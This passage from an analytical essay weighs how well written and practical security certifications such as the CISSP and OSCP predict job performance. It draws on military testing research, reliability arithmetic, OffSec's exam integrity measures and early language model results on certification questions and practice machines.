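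The department responded with the Job Performance Measurement project. It tested more than 15,000 service members and had cost almost $28 million by September 1989. To convince sceptics, its designers wanted a measure as close as possible to real work, so they built hands-on tests for 28 military jobs. The National Research Council describes the usual format as about 15 tasks over four to eight hours. Each task had 10 to 150 steps, and a trained observer marked every step as right or wrong.

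The Navy tested its machinist's mates in the engine rooms of their own ships. In one task, an alarm signalled that the main engine's oil pump was losing pressure. The sailor had to check that the standby pumps were working, use the gauges and valves to find the source of the problem, correct it if possible and report it. Since an observer can't see someone read a gauge, the sailor had to touch it and say what it showed.

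The Army began with about 800 tasks for each of nine jobs. Experts removed those that new soldiers didn't do, and the project's staff then dropped the rare ones, which left about 150. Fifteen experts ranked these by importance in a European war and estimated how many soldiers could do them. The project's scientists then chose 30. Soldiers performed about 15 of them in front of an observer and answered multiple-choice questions on all 30. The written questions covered the same tasks the soldiers performed, so differences in subject matter, which spoil any comparison of the CISSP with the OSCP, were much smaller here.

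Everyone in the main comparison was in their first tour of duty and had been in the job for at least six months. Their written and hands-on scores correlated as follows, in figures from the National Research Council:

| Type of job | Correlation between written and hands-on scores |
| --- | --- |
| Office and radio work | Administrative specialist 0.57, radio teletype operator 0.56, Navy radioman 0.54 |
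| Marine infantry | Machinegunner 0.61, mortarman 0.55, rifleman 0.52, assaultman 0.49 |
| Army combat | Tank crewman 0.47, infantryman 0.44, cannon crewman 0.41 |
| Mechanical work | Machinist's mate in the engine room 0.43 and in the generator room 0.39, vehicle and generator mechanic 0.35 |
| Other support | Medical specialist 0.46, motor transport operator 0.43, military police 0.37 |

The median correlation was about 0.47. Correlations were highest for office and radio work and for the Marines, and fairly low for mechanics. The type of job can't explain all the differences, because Marine riflemen and Army infantrymen do similar work, yet the correlation was higher for the Marines. Some of that difference may come from the tests, since each service wrote its own.

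Measurement error lowers all these figures. For the engine-room machinist's mates, the committee estimated that perfectly reliable tests would have correlated at 0.55 instead of 0.43. The psychologist John Hunter had reported corrected correlations as high as 0.80 between job knowledge and work samples, but the committee noted that his adjustments were large and relied on strong assumptions. Part of the error comes from the choice of tasks, because with only 15 tasks, scores depend partly on luck in which ones are chosen.

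### Can a written test stand in for a hands-on one?

The committee concluded that written tests could replace hands-on ones for some research purposes, such as checking whether an entrance test predicts performance. The two forms were not interchangeable by a strict standard, but the link between them was strong enough to support these uses. The committee wanted to know first whether the cheaper written tests would lead the services to the same decisions about which entrance tests to use.

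A correlation of 0.47 is much less reassuring for certifiers, who judge individuals. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 35% of the people in the top half on the written test would be in the bottom half on the hands-on test. Even people in the top half on the hands-on test may not be competent. Its designers chose tasks that would spread out the scores, and the committee criticised them for this because the scores didn't show how many service members could do their jobs adequately.

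Other substitutes were mostly worse. Job-specific ratings correlated with Army hands-on scores at only 0.18 to 0.28, and the written test correlated more strongly in all nine Army jobs. This complicates the meta-analyses, which mostly judge tests by how well they predict ratings. Ratings are a poor measure of hands-on skill, so for an employer who needs that skill, a work sample may be more useful than 0.33 suggests. But ratings may also reflect effort, leadership and discipline, which matter at work and which the hands-on tests deliberately left out. Because the project tested how well people can do the job, it doesn't show which of the two tests better predicts their day-to-day performance.

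The Air Force tried interviews in which people explained, with the equipment in front of them, how they would do a task. Interview scores correlated with hands-on scores at 0.81 for air traffic controllers, perhaps because talking is a large part of their job, and at 0.54 for jet engine mechanics.

The content of the questions also mattered. The Army wrote separate tests on the content of its training courses, and in seven of the nine jobs these correlated less with hands-on scores than the job knowledge tests did. For tank crewmen, the correlation was 0.23 for the training test and 0.47 for the job knowledge test. An exam based on a course syllabus may therefore be a weaker measure of practical skill than one based on a study of the job, such as the task analysis behind the CISSP.

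Scores on the written tests partly reflected the format. Scores on the ASVAB, also a paper test, correlated more strongly with the written test than with the hands-on test in all 13 jobs where researchers could compare them. The average gap between Black and nonminority service members was 0.78 standard deviations on the written job tests but only 0.36 on the hands-on tests. The committee warned that its data on minority groups were limited, but the difference is large and suggests that a written exam can exaggerate how much groups differ in their ability to do the work.

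Using both forms may predict performance only slightly better than using a knowledge test alone, because the two overlap. If a knowledge test has a validity of 0.40, a work sample has a validity of 0.33 and the two correlate at 0.47, the best weighted combination has a validity of about 0.43. This is only a rough estimate, since the numbers come from different studies.

### Why knowledge and skill go together in people

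Ability is one reason that answering questions and doing tasks have a correlation of 0.47, even though people can answer a question about an engine without fixing one. People who learn quickly tend to pick up both the facts and the procedures of a job, so those who know more also tend to be able to do more. The general part of the ASVAB correlated positively with hands-on performance in all 23 jobs for which the project reported results, with a median correlation of 0.26 before correction for range restriction and 0.38 after it.

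Ability alone doesn't fully explain the correlation between written and hands-on scores. Among nonminority service members, who made up most of the sample, the combinations of ASVAB tests that the services used for selection had an average correlation of 0.29 with hands-on scores and 0.43 with written ones. If those abilities were the only link between knowledge and skill, the written and hands-on scores would correlate at about 0.29 × 0.43, or 0.12. Range restriction and measurement error make this an underestimate, but other causes still account for much of the observed correlation.

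Practice is probably a large part of the rest. A mechanic who has repaired fifty engines has become better at repairing them and has also learned the names of the parts and the order of the steps. Hands-on scores for 7,093 service members rose with time in the job at every level of ability. But people in the top ability group did slightly better in their first year than people in the lowest group after more than three years. The researchers compared different people at each stage, so some of the apparent improvement could come from weak performers leaving.

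Knowledge also contributes to skill directly. The sailor who touched the right gauge had to know what it should read and which faults would lower the pressure. *Implications of Cognitive Psychology for Measuring Job Performance* (1991), a paper in the second volume of the National Research Council's report, describes learning a job as building up structures that integrate concepts and procedures. Some tasks need more of this knowledge than others. Among Marine riflemen, scores for finding their way across country correlated at 0.51 with a general aptitude score from the ASVAB, compared with 0.13 for live firing and 0.02 for throwing grenades. Breaking into a computer seems closer to navigation than to grenade throwing, so knowledge and skill may be fairly strongly linked in penetration testing, though the project included no such job.

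A knowledge test can therefore predict how well people will do a job without having them do it, as long as they gained their knowledge in the usual way, by studying and working. The link may or may not hold for a language model, which can read far more about a job than any person and may never have done it.

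## How much does a pass on a few practical tasks prove?

In a practical exam, candidates do the actual work, but only a small sample of it. Someone who passes the OSCP has broken into some of the exam's six machines, and an employer wants to know how they would do on others. How well the result predicts this depends partly on the exam's reliability, meaning how consistent a candidate's result would be across different tasks, graders and days.

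### Luck in the choice of tasks

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found that the choice of tasks in a hands-on test matters far more than disagreement between graders, which the first researchers to study such tests had mostly worried about. They analysed three sets of test results from American schools and two from the military's Job Performance Measurement project. In all five, the largest source of error was that different people did well on different tasks.

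| People tested | Share of variation from people being good at different tasks | Reliability of a single task | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.80 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 science pupils | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| 105 maths pupils | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| 120 pupils in a California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| 26 Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| 150 Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

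Differences between graders added almost nothing to the variation in scores, so one well-trained grader may be enough. Making the tasks more alike did less to make results consistent than one might expect. Pupils' results varied a good deal even across six versions of the same electrical puzzle.

Some of this variation may come from the day rather than the task. When 26 of the pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October, many did better on one task in May and on the other in October. This pattern accounted for 59% of the variation. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a follow-up to the 1993 study, explains that people usually do each task only once, so researchers can't tell whether someone did badly because the task didn't suit them or because they had a bad day. The difference matters little to a candidate who has just failed, since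 another exam might have gone better in either case.

Medical schools have the most experience with this. In their clinical exams, students move between stations and do a short task at each, such as examining an actor playing a patient. Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores*, concluded that overall scores are often not very reliable, and that having many stations and two examiners generally improves reliability. *Assessment formats in dental medicine* gives typical reliabilities of about 0.56 for exams with fewer than ten stations and 0.74 for those with more. A surgical exam in *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* had a reliability of 0.70 with eight stations and would have needed 14 stations to exceed 0.80, though only 13 trainees took it.

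Peng, Luo and colleagues, in *Impact of station number and duration time per station on the reliability*, offer some evidence on the other side. They found the highest consistency, 0.88, in clinical exams with five to ten stations of less than ten minutes each. But they were comparing different exams, and the short ones may have been better designed or had candidates of more varied ability. The result doesn't show that dropping stations would make an exam more reliable.

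### How reliability grows with the number of tasks

The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of a longer test from the correlation between single tasks. Suppose each task score is the sum of a general ability and a part peculiar to that task. If any two tasks correlate at r, ability accounts for a share r of the variance in a single score, and the peculiar part accounts for 1 − r. Averaging n tasks leaves the ability part unchanged but divides the variance of the peculiar part by n, because good and bad luck partly cancel out. Reliability is ability's share of what remains:

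R = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If any two tasks correlate at 0.2, an exam with four tasks has a reliability of 0.8/1.6, or 0.50, and one with twenty has a reliability of 4/4.8, or 0.83. Reliability is also the expected correlation between two versions of the exam with different tasks. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, someone in the top half on one four-task version has a 67% chance of being in the top half on another. With twenty tasks, the chance is 81%.

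Applying this to the OSCP takes some guesswork, because OffSec gives no reliability figures in its exam guide. The exam has six machines, but three are linked, so it may be closer to four separate tasks. The correlation between tasks is also unknown. It could well be higher than for a 15-minute school experiment, since each machine takes hours and requires several different steps. As an illustration only, here is the reliability for a range of assumptions:

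| Correlation between two tasks | 4 tasks | 6 tasks | 20 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.93 |

OffSec could replace the guesswork with a real estimate, because it has the scores of everyone who has taken the exam.

Written exams can use much weaker items and still be reliable. A test of 75 questions, the fewest scored questions a CISSP candidate can pass with, has a reliability of 0.80 even if any two questions correlate at only 0.05. The score is then a stable measure of what the candidate knows, but its reliability doesn't make it a measure of what they can do.

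### What this means for one candidate

Reliability describes a whole group of candidates. To see what it means for one person, imagine a simplified OSCP in which candidates either solve a task completely or get nothing for it. The linked machines count as one task worth 40 points, so a candidate needs them and at least two of the three 20-point stand-alone machines to reach 70. If p is the share of all OffSec's tasks that a candidate could solve, and the exam draws tasks at random, the chance of passing is:

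p × (3p² − 2p³)

A candidate who could solve 90% of the tasks passes 87% of the time. The pass rate falls to 55% for a candidate who could solve 70% and to 25% for one who could solve half. If half of a group could solve 90% of the tasks and the other half could solve 50%, the correlation between success on one task and success on another is 0.19, close to the figures for the Navy and the maths pupils. The real exam gives partial credit, so its pass rates would be somewhat higher.

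Retakes make it easier to pass by luck. With three attempts on fresh tasks, the 50% candidate has a 58% chance of passing at least once, even if they learn nothing between attempts.

Candidates' results don't always reflect what they learn between attempts. In *Getting the Most Value Out of the OSCP* (2025), a series published by the security company SpecterOps, an OSCP holder describes taking the exam three times. On the first attempt, the writer did well on the stand-alone machines but struggled with the linked ones, so they studied Active Directory, the system that the linked machines run on. On the second, they captured a single proof file, worth 10 points. They passed on the third. The writer blames poor reconnaissance, note-taking and time management, which may be right, but harder machines or a bad day could also explain why they scored lower on the second attempt despite knowing more.

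### How much is the exam like the job?

Adding more machines to the OSCP would make it more reliable, but wouldn't make it more like client work. OffSec says people who pass have shown their skills "in a real-world environment" and can carry out comprehensive security assessments. In an earlier post in the same series, SpecterOps' writer credits OffSec with going to great lengths to make the exam realistic, but lists 13 ways it differs from a real engagement.

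One large difference from client work is that nobody defends the exam machines, so OSCP candidates don't have to avoid detection. A client's security staff may notice the attack and ask the testers whether it is theirs. If nobody confirms that it is, they may treat it as a real break-in. Consultants also have to be more careful, and often ask the client before running a command that could lock people out of their accounts or take a system down.

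Every exam machine has a way in, so an OSCP candidate who has found nothing after three hours knows they have missed something. A consultant who has found nothing may be looking at a well-secured system, and has to decide when to stop and tell the client so. The exam also gives full marks for one complete route into a machine. A penetration test is meant to uncover as many flaws as possible, so a consultant has to keep looking after finding the first route.

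The exam also has a time limit of 23 hours and 45 minutes for six machines, which allows just under four hours each, or a little over two and a half for someone who sleeps for eight hours. The SpecterOps post suggests switching to another challenge after 60 to 90 minutes at most. This is sensible in an exam, but client engagements usually run for weeks, and a slow, persistent tester who finds the serious flaw on the fourth day may be worth more than a fast one who would never find it.

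The exam is harder than the job in some ways. Consultants seldom work alone, and they can use the automated tools that OffSec bans in the exam. A pass may therefore understate what someone could do in a team with the usual tools, and it reveals very little about their caution, stealth or dealings with clients. The SpecterOps writer describes the OSCP as an entry-level certification, despite its reputation for difficulty.

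### Leaks, proctoring and rotation

All of this assumes that candidates haven't seen the machines before. When an exam has so few tasks, leaks can greatly raise a candidate's chance of passing. In the simplified exam, a candidate who could solve half the tasks has a 25% chance of passing. A walkthrough of the linked set raises that to 50%, and adding a walkthrough of one stand-alone machine raises it to 75%.

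OffSec announced proctoring in July 2018, after more than six months of trials with volunteers. The company explained in *Offensive Security Online Exam Proctoring* (2018) that more people were trying to cheat as the OSCP became more popular. The proctor's main job was to check that the right person was taking the exam and working alone. At first, candidates could have a phone with them or let someone else into the room. OffSec's *Academic Policy*, updated in June 2026, now bans phones and contact with other people at the exam workstation.

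A proctor can catch a stand-in but will find it much harder to spot a candidate who has memorised a walkthrough. In January 2019 someone published solutions to several OSCP machines, saying that people were buying walkthroughs, that proctoring didn't stop them and that OffSec had ignored his warnings. According to the SpecterOps post, he claimed that the exam's format had let thousands of people cheat, though OffSec gave no figure of its own.

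OffSec's *Cheating Attempts and the OSCP* (2019) describes the company's response. It removed the leaked machines from the exam and added new ones within days, which it called standard procedure because such leaks "happen from time to time". OffSec also changes the exam regularly and often keeps several versions of a machine that look alike, so that a cheat with an old walkthrough won't notice the difference until the walkthrough fails. It leaves some known sellers alone because knowing what they sell makes their customers easier to catch. When it identifies a cheat, it searches past exams for others who used the same material. The company admitted that it misses some people.

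OffSec permanently retires exam machines. OffSec (2021) announced that it had moved five recently retired ones into its practice labs. But because the machines rotate, candidates who sit the exam at different times get different sets, and some sets will be harder than others. ISC2 allows for this on the CISSP by estimating the difficulty of every question, but OffSec's exam guide mentions no such adjustment.

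The security measures can also harm honest candidates. Exam reports are confidential, and OffSec may revoke a holder's certificate if someone else uses their report to cheat, however long ago the holder passed, according to OffSec's *What happens if someone is found to be cheating*. The SpecterOps post mentions several people who lost certificates after others leaked or stole their reports. It also describes a candidate in 2019 who used LinPEAS, a common tool for finding ways to gain more control of a machine. A recent update had made the tool carry out an attack automatically, which the rules forbid. OffSec failed the candidate but reportedly reversed the decision later.

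### Should candidates be allowed to use AI?

OffSec first banned ChatGPT by name in early 2023, as ITPro reported in *Offensive Security bans use of ChatGPT in cyber security certification exams*. It now bans all chatbots and language models in every exam except the one for the OSEE, an expert-level credential. OffSec gives three reasons: chatbots are now so capable that using one is like getting help from another person, typing exam details into one shares confidential material with an outside company, and candidates would rely on the AI instead of applying their own method. Candidates don't have to turn off AI features built into other software, such as Google's summaries above search results.

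TCM Security, which sells competing practical exams, by contrast lets candidates use AI, but not as a substitute for their own understanding, and they must report where, why and how they used it. The company argues in *AI Tools and Certification Exams* that a complete ban would disconnect its exams from how professionals now work.

An employer who wants to know what a person understands should prefer OffSec's rule, and one who wants to know how well they work with ordinary tools should prefer TCM Security's. But TCM Security's rule becomes harder to defend as the models improve. If a model could pass the exam with little help, graders would learn almost nothing about the candidate from a pass, and they would have only the candidate's own account of how much the model did.

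### What a pass or a fail tells an employer

A pass on a properly supervised practical exam is good evidence that the candidate can do this kind of work at least some of the time. A guess on a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, but a candidate is very unlikely to take control of a machine by guessing. The pass leaves uncertain how often the candidate could do it again, on other machines and under other conditions.

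An employer can learn something from either a pass or a fail on the simplified exam. Suppose half the applicants are strong candidates, who could solve 90% of tasks, and the other half could solve only 50%. After one attempt each, 78% of those who passed are strong, as are 14% of those who failed. Still, about one strong candidate in eight fails. If everyone has up to three attempts and the employer learns only that someone eventually passed, the 78% drops to 63%. Real candidates improve between attempts, so a late pass would be stronger evidence of skill than in this example.

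A single fail is harder to interpret than a pass, because it has more possible causes. The candidate may have lacked the skill, drawn unfamiliar machines, run out of time or documented a successful attack badly. Repeated fails are much stronger evidence of a lack of skill, since bad luck is unlikely to last through several exams.

Employers can get better evidence by setting their own tasks. When OffSec introduced proctoring, it called the OSCP an indicator of skill that hiring managers should be able to test for themselves. If tasks correlate at 0.2, adding four tasks to the simplified exam's four raises reliability from 0.50 to 0.67. The employer can also choose tasks that the OSCP leaves out, such as testing a system that may have no serious flaws or explaining a finding to a client.

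## What evidence is there from security work itself?

No published study seems to have compared holders of written and practical security certificates on job performance. There also seems to be no sound study that follows people who passed the OSCP, or did well in hacking competitions, into their later work. James and Callen (2018), in *Cybersecurity Certifications Matter*, acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether certification improves job performance at all. Their own evidence is 12 interviews within one researcher's professional network. The two questions they analysed were about contact between colleges and security professionals, and certifications came up four times.

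The closest evidence comes from military trainees who took a written test of computer knowledge and from experiments in which people with different backgrounds did the same security task.

### A written cyber test for recruits

The US Air Force led the development of a short knowledge test to help the armed forces choose applicants for computer and cyber jobs. According to *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test for Military Enlisted Technical Training* (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014), the developers listed 79 things that people in such jobs need to know, interviewed 72 military specialists and reduced the list to 39 suitable for beginners.

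*Cyber Selection Test Research Effort for U.S. Army New Accessions* (Canali, Wind and Willford, 2017) describes the finished test, which has 29 multiple-choice questions and takes 15 to 20 minutes. About 36% of it covers software and looking after PCs, 27% networks, 23% security (only about seven questions) and 14% programming. The test is far more elementary than the CISSP. A recruit might have to know what an IP address is, or whether a task calls for a spreadsheet or a word processor.

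The developers didn't design the test to certify skill. They treat knowledge partly as a sign of interest, because a recruit who builds computers at home will have picked up facts that others haven't. In the pilot, people who said they had bought computer parts or repaired computers tended to know more.

To see whether the test predicted anything, researchers gave an earlier version to 1,127 trainees at the start of eight Air Force and Navy technical courses. They then compared the scores with final course grades:

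| Measure | Correlation with final grade | After correction for range restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General aptitude (verbal and maths) | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Cyber knowledge test | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Reasoning with shapes | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Electronics knowledge | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Questions about background and hobbies | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The corrections are large, but they have a firmer basis than those Sackett and colleagues criticised, because the services had selected these trainees by aptitude score and knew how widely applicants' scores varied.

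The services already had the aptitude scores, so they needed to know how much the new test would add. Combining the two raised the correlation with grades from 0.41 to about 0.46. If aptitude and cyber knowledge had been unrelated, the combined correlation would have been √(0.41² + 0.37²), or 0.55, so the aptitude score already captured much of what the cyber test measured. After correction the gain was even smaller, from 0.73 to about 0.75, because general ability affects both scores and varies more among all applicants than among the trainees.

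The cyber test added more in a later sample of 118 Navy trainees on a redesigned network course, 42 of whom failed to graduate. It raised the correlation with average marks from 0.40 to 0.52, although the corrected gain was again only about 0.02. Trippe and colleagues argue that gains of this size are worth having when an organisation selects thousands of people a year. In June 2014 the Air Force began letting applicants who had missed the aptitude cut-off for a cyber job by five percentile points or less qualify with a high enough score on the cyber test.

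### What course grades leave out

A course grade measures how well someone learned what the instructors taught. Trainees on the Navy course had to score at least 70% on the test for each module, so the study mostly shows that one test predicts others. If the module tests were largely written, some of the correlation may reflect skill at taking written tests. Recruits who already know some networking, such as what an IP address is, also have a head start, which may shrink once everyone has spent two years running networks.

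The US Army came a little closer to measuring job performance by asking trainees to rate each other. In *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test*, Trippe, Jose and colleagues (2016) gave the 29-question test to 1,805 soldiers in their first week of training as information systems operators. Near the end of the course, fellow trainees rated 1,080 of them on work such as setting up a network and troubleshooting. Scores on the written test correlated at 0.33 with these ratings and at 0.41 with course grades. Soldiers whose scores would have put them in the top fifth of applicants finished with an average grade of 86%, compared with 74% for those who would have been in the bottom fifth.

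Peer ratings are a rough measure. Each soldier had fewer than three raters on average, and the raters agreed only moderately. They also tended to give a soldier nearly the same mark on all six scales, which suggests they were rating an overall impression. In a second, smaller job, the test correlated with the ratings at only 0.15, which was too weak to distinguish from chance among 168 people. The test predicted grades slightly better in that job than in the first.

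Another Army result makes me doubt that cyber knowledge explains most of the 0.33. The same soldiers took a test of general soldiering, which all enlisted soldiers have to know. Cyber test scores correlated with scores on that test at 0.36, slightly more than with ratings of the soldiers' computer work. So the cyber test was probably largely measuring general ability, or perhaps a habit of studying. High scorers were also somewhat less inclined to re-enlist, which matters to an employer who has just paid for their training.

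The military studies show that even a short, easy written test can predict success in technical training. They don't show how the same people performed in their jobs, and the jobs in the Army study consisted mainly of running networks, with security as one part. The studies also didn't include a practical exam to compare with the written test. Canali and colleagues add that knowledge tests go out of date and can miss capable people who have had little contact with technology.

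### Do experienced people find more flaws?

Some experiments have used real security tasks instead of course grades. In one, published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review by hand the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities of three common types. Nobody found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't reliably more accurate or effective.

Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. Some reviewers may have a lower threshold for reporting a problem, so a test that counts only correct findings would overstate their skill. False alarms hardly matter in the OSCP, but a client has to pay someone to investigate each one.

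*The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2018) reports that the code review experiment found no correlation between education and results, and a negative one between years of security experience and the number of vulnerabilities found. I wouldn't conclude that experience makes people worse at finding vulnerabilities. A study of 30 people has only a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, and estimates from such small samples can easily have the wrong sign.

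Allodi and colleagues ran an experiment on a different task, judging how serious a vulnerability is. They gave 73 people written descriptions of 30 vulnerabilities and 90 minutes to rate them all on seven scales from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, an industry standard. They then compared these ratings with the official ones from the group that maintains the standard. The participants were 35 computer science students with no security training, 19 students with three or four years of it, and 19 security professionals, typically with about six years' experience.

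Security knowledge clearly helped. The untrained students were wrong 47% of the time about whether an attack depends on special conditions outside the attacker's control, compared with 35% for both the trained students and the professionals. But the professionals did significantly better than the trained students on only one of the seven scales, which covers whether a user has to do something for the attack to work. They were wrong about this 28% of the time, against 45% for each group of students.

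These groups are small too, and the professionals all belonged to one Italian security community. Everyone was new to the task and had only a short description to work from, so the professionals couldn't use what they knew about particular systems. Still, the result fits the finding from other occupations that years of experience barely predict performance. It also suggests that formal study can prepare people well for a well-defined task, which is mildly encouraging for written exams. Neither experiment compared people with and without certificates.

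Both experiments also told participants what to work on, as exams do. Someone who can find a flaw in an exam may still miss it at work because they don't think to look for it. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about how they review code, and found that most developers didn't immediately mention security as something they focus on.

### What the industry's surveys ask

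Certifiers have plenty of figures on how professionals rate their certifications. ISC2's *Cybersecurity Career Accelerator*, published in June 2026, reports a survey of 1,533 security professionals in six countries. Of these, 67% said their vendor-neutral certifications (those not tied to one company's products) had been very impactful for their careers, almost the same as the 68% who said so of hands-on work experience. Also, 70% said these certifications had expanded their knowledge, and 67% said they had led to better pay.

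Everyone in the survey held at least one vendor-neutral certification, which excluded people who had failed the exam or saw no reason to take it. ISC2 says that the findings don't represent the wider profession. They also can't be used to measure the validity of holding a certificate. The validity coefficient is a correlation, which can't be calculated when everyone holds a certificate because the standard deviation of holding one is zero. Exam scores would still vary among the holders, but the survey didn't collect them.

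The respondents have also spent money and months of study on their certificates, which gives them a reason to think well of the certificates. Of the employed respondents, 91% were managers, whose jobs may involve little of the technical work that a practical exam tests.

The questions were about careers, not the quality of anyone's work. The item closest to job performance may only seem close because of a typing error. In the report's text, 69% of holders say that vendor-neutral certifications improved their ability to "complete" roles or projects, but the chart on the next page has "compete for". The chart is probably right, since most of its other items are about things like promotion, pay and getting a new job. ISC2's web summary, *The Value of Cybersecurity Certifications*, states that many respondents reported improvements in "job performance", but that isn't among the ten outcomes in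 the chart.

Managers' opinions of their staff are a bit more relevant. A fact sheet from NIST, the US standards agency, cites a survey in which 94% of respondents said that certified team members added value beyond the cost of certification. But those managers knew who was certified, and some had presumably approved the expense. To judge the added value, they would also have needed to compare certified staff with similar uncertified staff, which is hard to do from memory.

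### Why a valuable certificate may predict nothing

Pay and job advertisements provide good evidence of a certificate's *market value*, meaning what it does for the holder's prospects. This differs from its *predictive validity*, which is how well the exam result forecasts the holder's work. *What Skills Do Cyber Security Professionals Need?* (2025) found that employers expected some kind of certification in 50.2% of the security job advertisements it covered, most often the CISSP or the CISM, a certificate for security managers. The typical salary for a CISSP holder is $127,000, according to self-reported figures in ISC2's *Cybersecurity Careers Are Expanding, but Skills Must Be Proven* (2026). The NIST fact sheet gives a pay premium of 26% for an advanced certification such as the CISSP.

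A certificate can carry a premium of that size without having any predictive validity. Imagine a certifier that accepts only people with five years' experience and then tosses a coin to decide who passes. Half the workforce has the experience and earns $120,000, while the other half earns $80,000. Half of the experienced people hold the certificate. Holders then earn $120,000 on average and everyone else about $93,000, an apparent premium of 29%. Yet among experienced workers, the good ones are no more likely to hold the certificate than the bad ones. The premium would disappear if we compared only people with the same experience.

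Rules can produce a pay premium too. If a military contract requires certified staff, contractors will pay more for them whether or not they do better work. Job advertisements have a similar effect. People take the exam because employers ask for it, and employers may keep asking because so many good applicants have passed it. Conversely, a new practical exam might predict performance very well but not raise the pay of those who pass it, because recruiters haven't heard of it.

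Researchers also confuse a certification's value to employers with evidence of competence. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), whose human testers included several OSCP holders, cites hiring preferences and pay in an appendix as proof that certifications are "reliable competence indicators".

Market value is some evidence, because employers see their staff at work. If certified people were consistently useless, some employers would notice and stop paying extra. But employers learn slowly, and many still pay more for years of experience.

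### What it would take to find out

For a direct test, penetration testers at several consultancies could all take a written and a practical exam on their job. Over the next year, assessors who didn't know the exam results would grade the testers' client reports, with names removed, and count the flaws the testers missed and their false alarms. Collecting performance data in this field is feasible. One doctoral project obtained supervisors' ratings for 139 employees in a range of security jobs, though its main hypotheses were about ability, personality and motivation.

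The study would have to be large. Suppose the two exams correlate at 0.47, as the military's written and hands-on tests did, and their true validities are 0.40 and 0.33, the averages across occupations. Researchers would then need about 1,400 testers to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the gap were much wider, say 0.45 against 0.25, about 170 would be enough.

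Few consultancies employ even 170 testers, but certifiers deal with far more people. ISC2 has over 265,000 certified members and associates, and its software already estimates the ability of everyone who takes the CISSP exam. If employers shared performance records, ISC2 could at least measure how well its own exam predicts job performance, preferably including records for candidates who failed but work in security anyway.

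## How have language models done on security certification questions?

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have been answering security certification questions since at least 2023. Noever and Ciolino (2023) reported in *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored 100% on the OSCP exam.

In Noever and Ciolino's study, GPT-3.5 answered a set of questions that the researchers had labelled OSCP. It can't have taken the real OSCP exam, because every test in the study was multiple choice and the real exam has no multiple-choice questions.

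Noever and Ciolino don't give the number or source of their OSCP questions, and their appendix of scores seems to have no OSCP row. They took 5,197 questions from about 1,100 practice exams on ExamTopics, a site where people share exam questions, and added 940 synthetic questions for 49 certifications with a reputation for difficulty. A language model seems to have generated the synthetic questions, because the paper describes using one session to propose questions and another to answer them. I suspect the OSCP questions were synthetic, since there is no written OSCP exam to leak. If so, GPT-3.5 may have got full marks on questions that a similar model generated, and such a model would tend to produce questions that it can answer correctly.

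The scores that do appear in the appendix jump around a lot:

| Exam | GPT-3.5's score |
| --- | --- |
| Certified Ethical Hacker, version 10 | 80% |
| Certified Ethical Hacker, version 11 | 100% |
| Certified Ethical Hacker, version 12 | 50% |
| CompTIA PenTest+, first version | 0% |
| CompTIA PenTest+, second version | 100% |
| GIAC Penetration Tester | 30% |
| CISSP | 70% |

Luck probably explains why GPT-3.5 scored much lower on version 12 of the ethical hacking exam than on version 11, because the ExamTopics set averages fewer than five questions per exam. Noever and Ciolino counted any score above 70% as a pass, which means three right answers on a four-question exam. A model that gets half of all such questions right would pass 31% of the time. The set's thousands of questions are enough for a reliable overall average, but a score on any one exam is very weak evidence of what a model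 knows.

### GPT-3.5 on practice machines

*PentestGPT* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a better guide to how GPT-3.5 would have done on something like the OSCP. The researchers chose 13 machines from HackTheBox and VulnHub, two platforms where people practise penetration testing, and divided the attacks on them into 182 sub-tasks. Three certified testers then attacked the machines independently to check the list.

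The models couldn't operate a computer in this experiment, so people who held the OSCP did it for them. The model suggested a step, the tester carried it out and reported what happened, and the model suggested the next step. The testers had to follow the model's instructions exactly, even when they saw a mistake. They did help a little by operating graphical programs and correcting commands that would have worked in an older version of a tool.

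| Model | Easy machines (of 7) | Medium machines (of 4) | Hard machines (of 2) | Sub-tasks (of 182) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 42 |
| Bard (Google) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 95 |

GPT-3.5 completed one of 13 machines, an easy one. These weren't OSCP exam machines, so the result doesn't translate into an exam score.

GPT-3.5 completed nine of 12 sub-tasks that involved finding out which services a machine runs, the same number as GPT-4, but only four of 18 that involved analysing code. It failed most often because it lost track of what it had already found, and almost as often because its commands were wrong. All three models also tended to keep working on their latest finding and neglect more promising earlier leads. Multiple-choice questions are too short to test whether a model can keep track of what it has found.

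Deng and colleagues then built a scaffold, meaning software around a model that gives it things like memory and a plan of work. The scaffold, also called PentestGPT, kept a written tree of finished and unfinished tasks and used separate sessions to plan, write commands and summarise results. It completed 58.6% more sub-tasks than GPT-4 alone. It relied on the security knowledge already in the models, so much of their earlier difficulty was in organising the work.

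### CyberCertBench

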